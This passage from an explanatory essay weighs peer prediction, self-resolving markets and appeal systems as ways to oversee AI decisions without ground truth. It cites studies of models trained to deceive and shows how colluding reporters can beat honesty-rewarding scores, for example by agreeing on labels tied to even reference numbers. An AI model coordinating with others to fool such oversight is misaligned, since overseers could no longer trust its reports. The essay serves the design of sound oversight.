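Suppose half of the disputed decisions are faulty, and A and B are each right 80% of the time, independently. If both report honestly, they agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Without A's report, each of B's two possible verdicts would have a 50% chance. A therefore scores ln(0.68 / 0.5), or 0.31, when they agree and ln(0.32 / 0.5), or −0.45, when they don't.

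| What A does while B is honest | How often A matches B | A's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 68% | 0.07 |
| Always reports "faulty" | 50% | −0.07 |
| Reports the opposite of what A believes | 32% | −0.21 |

Honest reporting gets the highest score as long as B is honest. But if the two agree to call a decision faulty whenever its reference number is even, they match every time and score 0.31, more than four times the score for honesty, even though their reports are worthless. If the operator recalculates the probabilities from their reports, the score rises to ln(1 / 0.5), or 0.69.

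A different rule prevents the simplest form of this, in which everyone always gives the same answer. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) divide the cases into two batches and count how often each combination of reports occurs. Suppose that in each batch of ten, two judges both say "faulty" four times, both say "sound" four times and disagree once each way. Each batch's score is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts, or 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. Each judge is paid the product of the two batch scores, 15 × 15 = 225. A judge who always says "faulty" is paid nothing, because both products in each batch's score are then zero.

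Judges who follow the reference numbers still do better, scoring 5 × 5 = 25 per batch and earning 625. A judge who reverses every report scores −15 in both batches and earns the same 225 as an honest one. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves more generally that, for a large class of rules, honesty can't pay strictly more than certain schemes in which everybody agrees to swap the labels. An operator therefore needs some cases with known answers, such as seeded faults, to find out what "faulty" means in practice.

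### What tests of peer prediction found

Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy on factual questions by more than 10% compared with existing methods. To test whether peer prediction could also undo dishonesty, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the model calculating the scores had only 0.135 billion parameters and the researchers gave it no correct answers.

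Qiu and colleagues also compared peer prediction with asking a model directly how good an answer was. Direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. They explain that a weak model can't work out the answer itself, so it depends heavily on other reports, and a misleading report does more damage to its predictions.

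The advantage can disappear when the scorer is stronger. In one comparison, scores from a scorer with 7 billion parameters had a correlation of −0.16 with correct answers, compared with 0.24 for a direct judge of the same size. Average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across mathematical topics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. Peer prediction may therefore help least with disputes about values, where an operator most needs an alternative to ground truth.

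Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a model whether two responses come from the same source instead of which is better. When they manipulated the responses, this method still ranked a faithful pair above a problematic one 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for direct judges and 50% for guessing. They warn that the method can fail if reporters add overlapping but useless material, as the pair with the reference numbers did.

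Coordination among the models is the main weakness. In one of Qiu and colleagues' experiments with four models, the scores favoured deception when two or more of the models were deceptive. A much smaller scorer did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The researchers told these models to deceive but not to coordinate, so deliberate coordination could be harder to detect.

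People can also coordinate on false answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game. Because the payments encouraged this coordination, the workers reported less truthfully than people who had no financial reason to be honest.

A small group may not benefit from lying together, because its members lose points whenever the rule compares them with honest reporters. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) calculates how large a group can be before lying benefits its members. Recruiting more independent reporters therefore helps. But if all the reporters can coordinate after seeing the evidence, no payment rule makes honesty strictly the best choice, according to *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014).

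Peer prediction also suits a bounty poorly, because a challenger who finds a fault that nobody else noticed will disagree with the other reporters and may lose money even though the report is correct. The operator can use peer prediction to decide which reports deserve a closer look, but someone who examines the evidence should make the final decision.

### Faults nobody can verify cheaply

Some faults take years to appear. Suppose an overseer approves a tutoring program that improves students' marks but leaves them worse at solving problems on their own. A jury can't confirm this right away, and a challenger may not want to wait five years for a reward. For someone who values money 10% less for each year of delay, $1,000 today is worth the same as about $1,690 in five years. The operator could pay a small amount now for a plausible report and put the rest in escrow until the evidence arrives.

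*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes markets that settle without anyone learning the outcome. They have the same weakness as peer prediction, because participants who expect everyone after them to repeat an empty answer have no reason to give a better one. Repeating empty answers is a poor way to make money, since almost nobody earns anything, but the operator still learns nothing.

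In other disputes, people have the same facts but disagree about what they mean. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market that required "permanent" peace when the deal was only an interim agreement. An AI overseer has the same difficulty if its instructions forbid "unfair" treatment, because more evidence won't settle whether a policy is unfair if people disagree about fairness.

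The operator can reduce such disputes by giving examples in advance and publishing past rulings, though it is unclear how much this would help. Wen and colleagues found that models could barely predict from a market's rules whether a dispute would arise (the best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance), and suggest that most disputes come from events rather than wording. But the models may have been bad at spotting ambiguity. When jurors remain divided over values, the operator could return the deposit, pay no reward and publish the split, which is more honest than recording a fault that half the jury rejects.

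### Appeals

Appeals let an operator spend most of its jurors' time on the hardest cases. Suppose jurors err independently, one juror decides each case with 80% accuracy, and the loser can appeal to five new jurors. Everyone who loses unfairly appeals, and so do a quarter of those who lose fairly. If the jurors give 100 individual verdicts a month, the operator can settle about 33 cases, with fewer than one wrong decision on average. Assigning three jurors to every case would also settle about 33, but with three or four wrong decisions.

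Appeals also make false reports much less profitable. If the developer appeals every false report that the first juror upholds, only about 1% of false reports succeed, far below the 20% at which they become profitable. The developer might also appeal correct verdicts to wear challengers down. *SoK* supports larger juries on appeal and higher bonds, which make persistent disputes more expensive. The operator should refund the bond when an appeal succeeds, or only wealthy challengers will be able to afford to get a bad ruling corrected.

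A second hearing is much less useful if the same people or models decide it. The suit market went through more than one dispute, but UMA's token holders still made the final decision. An appeal against an AI adjudicator's decision should go to people, and an appeal against a developer's decision should go to someone the developer doesn't pay.

Courts are the last resort and can compensate people for a wrong ruling long after it has taken effect. In *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, Vigna (2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of deciding outcomes can be manipulated.
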